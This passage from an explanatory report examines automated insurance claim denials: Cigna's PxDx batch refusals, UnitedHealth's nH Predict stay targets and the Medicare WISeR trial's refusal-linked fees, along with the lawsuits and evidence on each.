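Unlike EviCore, PxDx deals with treatment that patients have already had. The doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the two codes match on the list, the system can approve the claim automatically. If they don't, it marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former employees said that the directors signed these refusals electronically in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said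 that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

According to company documents, Cigna's medical directors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case and refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna sent its directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica does not report that Cigna tied pay to these numbers.

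Managers could increase refusals by adding a procedure to the list. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage, which Cigna then covered for every condition without review. They estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. They acknowledged in their presentation that it would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

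In one document, the company estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 95% of refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

### What a signature can mean

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. A doctor cannot do this in 1.2 seconds. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that speed takes 100 hours. At EviCore's pace of four minutes a case, it would take 20,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 60 doctors full time for two months.

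Even at that speed, a doctor's signature could reflect a medical judgement about the list as a whole. A doctor who had studied the list might vouch for all of it, and sign each batch to confirm that Cigna was applying a rule she accepted. Muney defended the system in similar terms, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would add expense and require many more doctors. This arrangement would be sensible for a test that never helps patients with a given condition.

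But the signature can't mean that the doctor considered this patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified. The appeal doctor had reviewed the case and still upheld the refusal, so giving reviewers more time would not have been enough to correct every mistake.

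According to the former employees, the doctors had no patient file to check the output against, so automation bias is a poor description of what happened in the batches. The doctors kept the formal authority to refuse or pay, but the people who decided what went on the list had the real authority.

It is less clear whether the law accepts this kind of signature. Maryland's insurance regulator said a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the program said his team had worried about a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

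### Cigna's account and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a refusal after treatment does not deny anyone care. A spokesperson later told Forbes that PxDx was a "simple tool" that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" (quoted in Becker's ASC Review, *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully deny claims*). In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but a fixed list can automate a decision whether or not it is called one.

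PxDx plausibly speeds up payment for claims that match the list, but that doesn't explain its use for the nerve test, which Cigna had already been paying for without review. The published figures leave out how many claims PxDx approves, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 300,000 refusals were a small or large share of the claims it handled.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna has said the suits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

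Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that two of the named plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx because it had not been used to refuse their claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd accepted this argument for three plaintiffs, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported. Even people who sued over PxDx had apparently been unable to tell whether it had been used to refuse their claims. Drozd also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits under federal law, but let the remaining plaintiffs pursue other claims under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law.

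By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). In the stipulation, the two sides agreed to a new timetable, subject to the judge's approval, that gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

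## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the targets set for its care staff

Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. At naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, case managers compiled the files and often spoke to the patients. But the company judged case managers partly on how closely their patients' stays matched the length a computer had predicted.

NaviHealth managed post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) for Medicare Advantage plans run by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and smaller insurers. Much of the public evidence about its prediction tool, nH Predict, comes from Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the company for the health news site STAT. They used internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

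### From a prediction to the end of payment

An older person who breaks a hip may go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides daily therapy or medical care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage plan must cover the same basic benefits, but the government pays it a fixed amount per member, so the plan saves money when a member goes home sooner.

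After the patient arrives, a naviHealth case manager enters the diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. nH Predict compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates the hours of therapy, the length of stay and a discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

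The prediction is based on how long earlier patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, whose study of the cost-based health score raised a similar problem, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support, how accessible the home is and what the patient can afford. A patient who leaves on day 20 to avoid the co-payments that start afterwards is recorded as having stayed 20 days, whether or not she has recovered.

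An average is also a poor deadline for ending payment. Suppose five similar patients need 11, 13, 15, 20 and 26 days of care. The average, 17 days, is a reasonable prediction for each of them, but if the insurer stops paying for all five on day 17, one patient loses three days of needed care and another loses nine. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, warned that the neediest patients would suffer most from this. NaviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performed.

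The case manager also scheduled her work around the predicted date. According to a training document, she was to mention the date on her first visit, so that a refusal would not surprise the patient, and again 24 to 48 hours before the refusal. As the date approached, she gathered the medical records and either asked for more days or recommended that payment stop. A doctor, whom naviHealth called a physician medical reviewer, made the final decision.

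The patient could then appeal to an outside contractor, which typically added several days to the stay. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. She said this review nearly always ended in another refusal. NaviHealth replied that a second refusal can be justified, for example, after someone has installed the ramp a patient needed at home.

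Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member in Wisconsin, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost two appeals but stayed, which cost almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

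### Three per cent, then one per cent

UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. Former employees said managers had used nH Predict's prediction as a guide but began treating it as a date to meet after the purchase. In 2022, the company set case managers a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

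The company calculated the percentage across all of a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow nearly 14 extra days across the whole group, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five. If one patient caught pneumonia and needed another week, the case manager would miss the 1% target unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

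The change may have been smaller than it looks from the percentages. The 2023 target included "short stays", which the 2022 document did not mention. In these, patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, which would have offset some longer stays.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines for filing paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show how much the target contributed to her dismissal. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were appealing.

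UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said the tool is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that medical directors make any decision to refuse care under Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into why when someone missed it, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients.

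The internal documents support the company's point that it measured stays across a group. But a group target gives a case manager a reason to hesitate over each extra day, and the documents list the target among an individual case manager's goals for the year.

There were good reasons to want shorter stays. Nursing homes had a history of keeping patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid them to. Most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Some studies found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, though these studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier. Several former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how managers applied it.

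The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to help predict the length of a patient's stay, but may not end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Whether naviHealth complied therefore depends largely on what its doctors did with each file.

The case manager had the information, but a doctor made the decision and could do so without reading everything. In 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept rejecting their requests for longer stays, including some for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document. If a doctor relied on the case manager's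 recommendation, a target that changed the recommendation could change the outcome, even if the doctor had no target.

### When disagreeing is worth the cost

A simple model shows how such a target can change decisions without changing anyone's medical opinion. Let *q* be a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the prediction is wrong for this patient, and *v* the value to her of correcting it. Let *k* be what an override costs her in time and risk of reprimand. She overrides when

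*qv* > *k*, or equivalently *q* > *k*/*v*

If *v* is 5 and *k* is 1, she overrides the prediction when she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong. If management raises *k* to 4, she needs to be more than 80% sure. If she is 60% sure that the prediction is wrong for a patient, that patient gets more days when *k* is 1 and loses payment when *k* is 4.

NaviHealth's case managers had to ask a doctor for more days, and those whom Ross and Herman interviewed said most of their requests failed. If a request succeeds half the time, its expected value halves, and the case manager asks only when *q* exceeds 2*k*/*v*. If *k* is 1, she needs to be 40% sure. If *k* is 4, she would need to be 160% sure, so she never asks. The doctor would then see few requests and might take this as a sign that the predictions were accurate.

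The penalty from McLaughlin and Spiess in the Keller example works differently because it applies only to overrides that prove to be mistakes. If that penalty is *Δ* and there are no other costs, she overrides when *qv* > (1 − *q*)*Δ*, which means *q* > *Δ*/(*v* + *Δ*). The table shows how sure she must be in each case when *v* is 5.

| Size of the cost or penalty | Cost falls on every override | Cost falls on every request, and half succeed | Penalty falls only on mistaken overrides |
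| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | Never acts | 44% |
| 6 | Never acts | Never acts | 55% |

A reviewer who is certain that an automated decision is wrong will always override it if only mistakes are penalised, but may not if every override is penalised. Former naviHealth employees described the second kind of penalty, saying that extra days counted against them even if the patient needed them. The company said that supervisors looked into the reasons for a missed target, which suggests something closer to a penalty for mistakes. If supervisors had excluded justified days from the calculation, case managers would have had much less reason to stay silent about patients who clearly needed more time.

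Formal discipline is only one reason staff may hesitate to depart from a prediction. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may treat a recommendation as the default and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. A naviHealth training document encouraged staff to treat the prediction this way. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, it told case managers to answer that the projection already reflected similar patients, and suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" The nurse might have a good answer, such as stairs at home that the patient could not climb. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, excessive deference keeps private information of this kind out of the decision.

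### Refusals before a stay begins

Insurers can also refuse to pay for a nursing facility before the patient arrives. In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, which gives figures on these refusals that the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers had not previously disclosed. The table draws on that report.

| Insurer | Post-acute refusal rate in 2022, compared with its rate for all requests | Change over the period |
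| --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealthcare | About 3 times as high (22.7% against 7.6%) | Post-acute rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 |
| CVS | About 3 times as high | Post-acute rate was fairly stable, but requests needing approval rose 57.5% while enrolment grew about 40% |
| Humana | More than 16 times as high | Refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% from 2020 to 2022 |

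UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the insurer. Its overall refusal rate barely changed over the same period, so the increase would not have been visible in the public figures.

The timing is consistent with naviHealth's methods having increased refusals, but it does not show that nH Predict was the cause, because UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software. Staff who tried one model refused more requests, which the minutes of a company meeting attributed to contrary evidence that the first review had missed. The figures also cover requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay, so they cannot show the effect of the length-of-stay targets.

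The company and some employees disagree about whether nH Predict affected admissions. A slide in a 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation shows a care coordinator using the tool to determine where a patient should go after hospital. The company told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the slide was wrong if it meant the tool decided admissions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

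Until November 2023, NaviHealth also did not let its frontline staff approve skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff had to send these requests to the company's doctors, and employees said the doctors almost always refused. As with EviCore's dial, managers could affect the result by choosing which requests went to a reviewer. NaviHealth said it sent these requests to doctors because the cases were complex. It disputed the employees' description but said it did not know its own refusal rates.

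### The claim of a 90% error rate

In November 2023, relatives of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members sued the company in Minnesota. They claimed that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, because about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. According to Ars Technica, they argued that these reversals made it obvious the algorithm was wrongly denying coverage. The Hospitalist reported that, according to the complaint, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

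The plaintiffs' two figures, that patients appeal 0.2% of refusals and win 90% of those appeals, are compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals. Patients appeal 20 of them and win 18. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 18, if all of those were correct, to 9,998, if none were.

In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, the error rate lies between

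*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*)

The two limits differ by 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits by the same amount.

The 0.2% figure is doubtful for decisions to end rehabilitation. Ross and Herman report that Medicare Advantage members filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against such decisions in 2022. If members appealed only 0.2% of those decisions, insurers would have ended payment more than 113 million times that year, in a programme with about 31 million members. The figure may refer to refusals of every kind.

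Federal inspectors have since published better figures on admissions. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and 95% of the appeals succeeded. With these figures, the formula gives an error rate between about 17% and 99%. That range is still very wide, but even 17% would be serious.

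Even the lower limit assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. KFF suggests that an insurer may reverse a denial because any denial it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's quality rating. The upper limit assumes that every failed appeal deserved to fail, although Millam lost twice before a judge found in her favour.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, also analysed the refusal and appeal rates that federal rules required insurers to post for 2025. Its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests on average. UnitedHealth had the highest rate, at 17%, and Elevance the lowest, at 5%. These rates cover all medical services except prescription drugs, so they are only weak evidence of how often insurers refused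 nursing care.

Appeals overturned 67% of the contested refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The higher rate doesn't prove that Medicare Advantage insurers make more mistakes. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three where an upheld refusal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may lead insurers to look harder at the first appeal. Some refusals are also reversed because the original request lacked a document. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, so outsiders cannot calculate even the wide range above for a particular company.

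An insurer could also lower its overturn rate without making better decisions overall. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, according to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But an insurer that took extra care only with patients likely to appeal would lose fewer appeals while its other refusals stayed as inaccurate as before.

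Reviewing a sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, gives a much better estimate of how often refusals are wrong. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed such a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many insurers and services, and nobody has published an equivalent for naviHealth's decisions to end stays.

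### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The court has not yet tested the 90% claim. UnitedHealth asked it to dismiss the case, arguing that federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. Judge John Tunheim agreed about most of the claims, including insurance bad faith and unjust enrichment, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts continue.

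These two legal claims survived because they concern who made the decisions. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and the plaintiffs say the company used nH Predict instead. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the court could consider whether UnitedHealthcare had broken this promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care. The court allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove their allegation but did not find that it was true.

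UnitedHealth then proposed limiting the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, some going back to January 2017, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include internal analyses of nH Predict, records of the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and performance reviews and pay data for care coordinators and medical directors. The pay data could show whether the doctors also had a financial reason to follow the prediction, which the published documents do not establish.

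The magistrate judge wanted the older records as a baseline and cited the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' finding that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute refusal rate had more than doubled. The judge's order dates the insurer's first use of naviHealth and nH Predict to 2019, but the subcommittee says UnitedHealthcare moved its post-acute services to naviHealth in 2021. The date affects any before-and-after comparison because the refusal rate rose by about two percentage points between 2019 and 2020 and by nearly 12 points over the next two years.

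In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for their plans, because a plan in which software decides is worth less than one with the promised review by clinicians. On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the "filed-rate doctrine", which can bar damages based on prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed a week later, the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. Expert reports were then due within weeks, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class. Judges in separate appeals such as Millam's have ruled that particular patients should have kept their coverage, but the Minnesota court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced a doctor's judgement.

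## WISeR, a Medicare trial in which review companies share the savings

Outsiders know about EviCore's risk contracts mainly from former employees and internal documents. Traditional Medicare now has a similar arrangement, but its payment formula is public. Since January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has used six technology companies to review requests for certain treatments in six states. It pays them a share of the savings, which they earn only when they refuse a request. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, will run until the end of 2031.

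Doctors in traditional Medicare could usually treat a patient first and bill afterwards. According to AcademyHealth, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, almost two per member, while traditional Medicare made about one for every 50 beneficiaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the trial as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in the programme's history.

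### What the companies review

Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The reviews cover 13 kinds of treatment, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and bioengineered skin substitutes for covering wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency picked services with a history of fraud, waste or overuse, and left out emergencies and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

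The case for checking is strongest for skin substitutes. Medicare's average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. In 2024, traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on the trial's services, and $10.3 billion of that went to skin substitutes. However, the trial reviews skin substitutes only in states where Medicare already has a local coverage rule for them.

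CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes two routes a doctor can take. She can ask for prior authorisation, and the company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days. Or she can treat the patient without asking and then submit her claim. Medicare's regional claims contractor holds the claim while the company reviews it. The company asks for the medical records, and if the doctor doesn't send them within 45 days, the contractor refuses to pay. The second route avoids a wait before treatment, but the doctor risks not being paid for it.

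The companies use AI to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the trial does not change. CMS wants the software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but the software may not refuse one without a licensed clinician's review. Virtix Health tells doctors that its technology helps match requests to the criteria and "does not issue denials".

A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with a company clinician with expertise in the condition. She can also treat the patient anyway, let the contractor refuse the claim, and appeal. The formal right of appeal applies only to refused claims, so there is nothing to appeal if the patient goes without the treatment.

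### What a refusal pays

CMS calculates the payment for a refused request in four steps. It starts with a regional benchmark, *B*, which is what Medicare has recently spent on average in that area when a patient received the service, leaving out the patient's own share of the bill. It then subtracts a discount, *d*, equal to the proportion of claims for the service that contractors in the state refused on medical grounds in 2025. Medicare was already making those savings, so the company gets no credit for them. The company's share of the remainder is 25%. (Some earlier accounts, including one by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave a figure of up to 20%.) Finally, CMS multiplies the result by a quality adjustment, *m*, of 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and timeliness:

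payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *m*

Suppose an implant has a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, and the company has a top quality score. These numbers are invented, but the formula is CMS's. The payment is $4,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = $900. What the company finally receives depends on what happens next:

| What the company and the doctor do | Final payment |
| --- | --- |
| The company approves the first request | $0 |
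| The company refuses and the doctor gives up | $900 |
| The company refuses, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | $0 |
| The company refuses the first request and two resubmissions within 120 days | $900 |
| The company refuses, and the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0 |
| The company refuses, then approves a new request made after 120 days | $900 |

If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. For a claim the company reviews after treatment, the formula is the same but starts from the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

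CMS says a company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. But under the guide's definitions, a request made after 120 days or by a different doctor counts as new, so refusing it could earn a second payment. The 120-day limit also explains the last row of the table. An approval after a long enough gap does not cancel the payment for the original refusal, even if the patient needed the treatment all along.

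### Accuracy or refusal

CMS argues that this design rewards accuracy. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* points out that the company bears the cost of every resubmission, so a careless refusal creates work and may earn nothing. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments to companies that make too many mistakes.

A short calculation shows when those costs would be enough to stop a company that cared only about its fees. Let *F* be the fee for a refusal, *s* the chance that the refusal stands, and *h* the extra cost of refusing, which includes the clinician's time and any resubmissions. Approving earns nothing, so refusing is more profitable when

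*sF* > *h*, or equivalently *s* > *h*/*F*

If *h* is $45, refusing the implant is worthwhile whenever the refusal has more than a 5% chance of standing (45/900 = 0.05). For an injection with a $400 benchmark and the same discount, the fee is only $90, so the chance must exceed 50%. Resubmission costs therefore protect patients who need cheap treatments much better than those who need expensive ones.

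The fee also depends on whether the refusal stands, and a refusal can stand even if it was wrong. CMS's argument works if doctors challenge most wrongful refusals. But if a busy clinic drops a request because it can't spare anyone to resubmit it, the company earns as much as it would for refusing a useless operation. Doctors and patients may well give up often, as they do with most refused requests for skilled nursing facilities in Medicare Advantage.

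The quality adjustment is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company in the top quality band earns $900 from each of 1,000 refusals that stand, or $900,000 in total. In the bottom band, it would receive $810,000, but it could make up the loss with 112 more refusals that stood. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained CMS's internal records on the trial, makes the same criticism, noting that low scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%.

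CMS has stronger penalties. It can withhold payment, require a corrective action plan or remove a company from the trial. Removal would cost a company all its future fees, and that loss could outweigh the gain from many wrongful refusals if the company thought removal was likely.

Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek, a Medicare policy expert at KFF, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI* that the scheme "essentially incentivizes" the review companies "to deny requests". A group of health economists argued in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* that the trial could save money and spare patients unnecessary treatment, but they want close monitoring because a company earns more when it refuses more requests.

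Doctors have a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays them for each service, so a clinic that recommends an unnecessary implant earns more than one that doesn't. Without review, nothing counters that incentive. WISeR gives review companies an opposing incentive to refuse treatment, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out, and a mistake in either direction harms the patient.

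CMS could have paid for the same reviews without tying the money to refusals. Medicare normally pays its claims contractors for reviews based on what the work costs them, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A contractor paid this way gains nothing directly from a refusal, but it also has less reason to look hard for waste.

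Medicare has used contingency fees before. Its recovery auditors look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has already paid. They keep a percentage of the overpayments they recover, and also earn fees for finding underpayments. A recovery auditor's wrong decision can cost a hospital money and lead to years of appeals, but the patient has already had the treatment. If a WISeR company wrongly refuses prior authorisation, the patient may never get the treatment.

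In the Federal Register notice that established WISeR (2025), CMS cited evidence that earlier prior authorisation schemes had cut Medicare's spending. One of them, for scheduled ambulance journeys, did not harm the quality of care or access to it. This is good evidence that Medicare can require prior authorisation for some services without harming patients, but weaker evidence about the effects of WISeR's fees, which the notice called a "novel payment approach".

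### The clinicians who confirm refusals

Clinicians in this trial have formal authority to stop a refusal, because each one needs a clinician's agreement. They also receive the patient's records, which the doctors who signed Cigna's PxDx batches did not open. On paper, the rule is a better safeguard than Cigna's was. Whether it works depends on how much time clinicians have to review each case and what happens when they disagree with the software.

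CMS's guide sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on a clinician's caseload, and unlike Allstate's agreement with regulators, it doesn't restrict how the companies reward their reviewers. EFF's summary of the released records gives no figures for caseloads, pay, or how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation. The public record therefore doesn't show whether clinicians rubber-stamp refusals.

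Under the payment formula, if the software recommends refusing the $4,000 implant and the clinician approves it, her employer has paid for her time and loses the chance to earn $900. The company might accept that cost for the sake of accurate reviews, or it might set a quota that leaves her no time to build a case for approval. The rule that a clinician must review every refusal would not show which choice the company had made.

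Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect automation bias to weaken clinician review, especially if clinicians have heavy workloads. CMS's audits would be better evidence than how often clinicians disagree with the software, because the audits check whether decisions follow the coverage rules. Clinicians could disagree very rarely because the software's recommendations are sound.

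### Fewer treatments in the first six months

The best evidence on the trial's effects so far is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. The study used a database of more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics across the country, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

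Neprash and Barnett counted how often traditional Medicare patients received the trial's services each month. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in the six WISeR states with the change everywhere else. The data covered 2024 and 2025, before the trial, and January to June 2026, after it began. If injections had fallen by 20 a month in a typical WISeR state and by 5 in a typical state elsewhere, for example, they would have attributed a fall of 15 to the trial. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes national trends, such as a new drug that reduced demand for injections in every state.

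They found that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Services that did not need prior authorisation showed no significant change, TechTarget reports. This makes a general disruption to health care in the six states a less likely cause of the fall.

The size of the effect is not surprising, since AcademyHealth concludes from earlier research that prior authorisation reliably reduces use of the services it targets. The study does not show whether patients needed the treatments they missed, which Neprash called the key question. The 15% fall could be made up entirely of injections that would not have helped, or it could include many that would have relieved pain.

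It is also unclear how much of the fall came from refusals. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, as doctors did in Vermont after EviCore took over reviews there. Some patients may still have been waiting for a decision. If a company's backlog moved an injection from June to August, the study would count it as a treatment that did not happen. Later data could show a smaller effect, because the first six months included the worst of the technical problems, or a larger one, because the reviews applied only to treatment from 15 January onwards.

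### Early refusals and delays

Refusals were common at first. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the trial. EFF found that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

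These rates are far above the 7.7% that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2024. The comparison is unfair to WISeR, though, because CMS chose services it already suspected doctors of overusing, and because a first request can fail when the doctor leaves out a document. The published figures don't separate refusals for missing paperwork from those based on medical judgement. Doctors were also new to the process and may since have learned what to send.

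In Ohio, the fee was not the only influence on early decisions. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS kept to the start date, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, even though it would earn nothing from those approvals under the payment formula.

The delays are better documented than the wrongful refusals. CMS expected answers within 72 hours, but EFF's records show that companies missed this deadline for a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio reported patients crying in pain while they waited, and one said it had taken more than six weeks in some cases to get the tracking number required for a claim. These complaints come from a feedback survey, so they show that serious delays happened but not how many patients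 had them.

CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an epidural. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. He eventually got the injection, so a count of refusals, or of treatments over a whole year, might not reflect the delay or the extra trip.

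The formula gives companies little reason to spend money on faster reviews, such as by hiring people to clear a backlog. An approval earns nothing whether it is prompt or late, apart from its effect on the quality score. CMS has therefore had to rely on direct enforcement. Within three months it had sent requests for information or corrective action plans to at least four of the six companies. The law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit.

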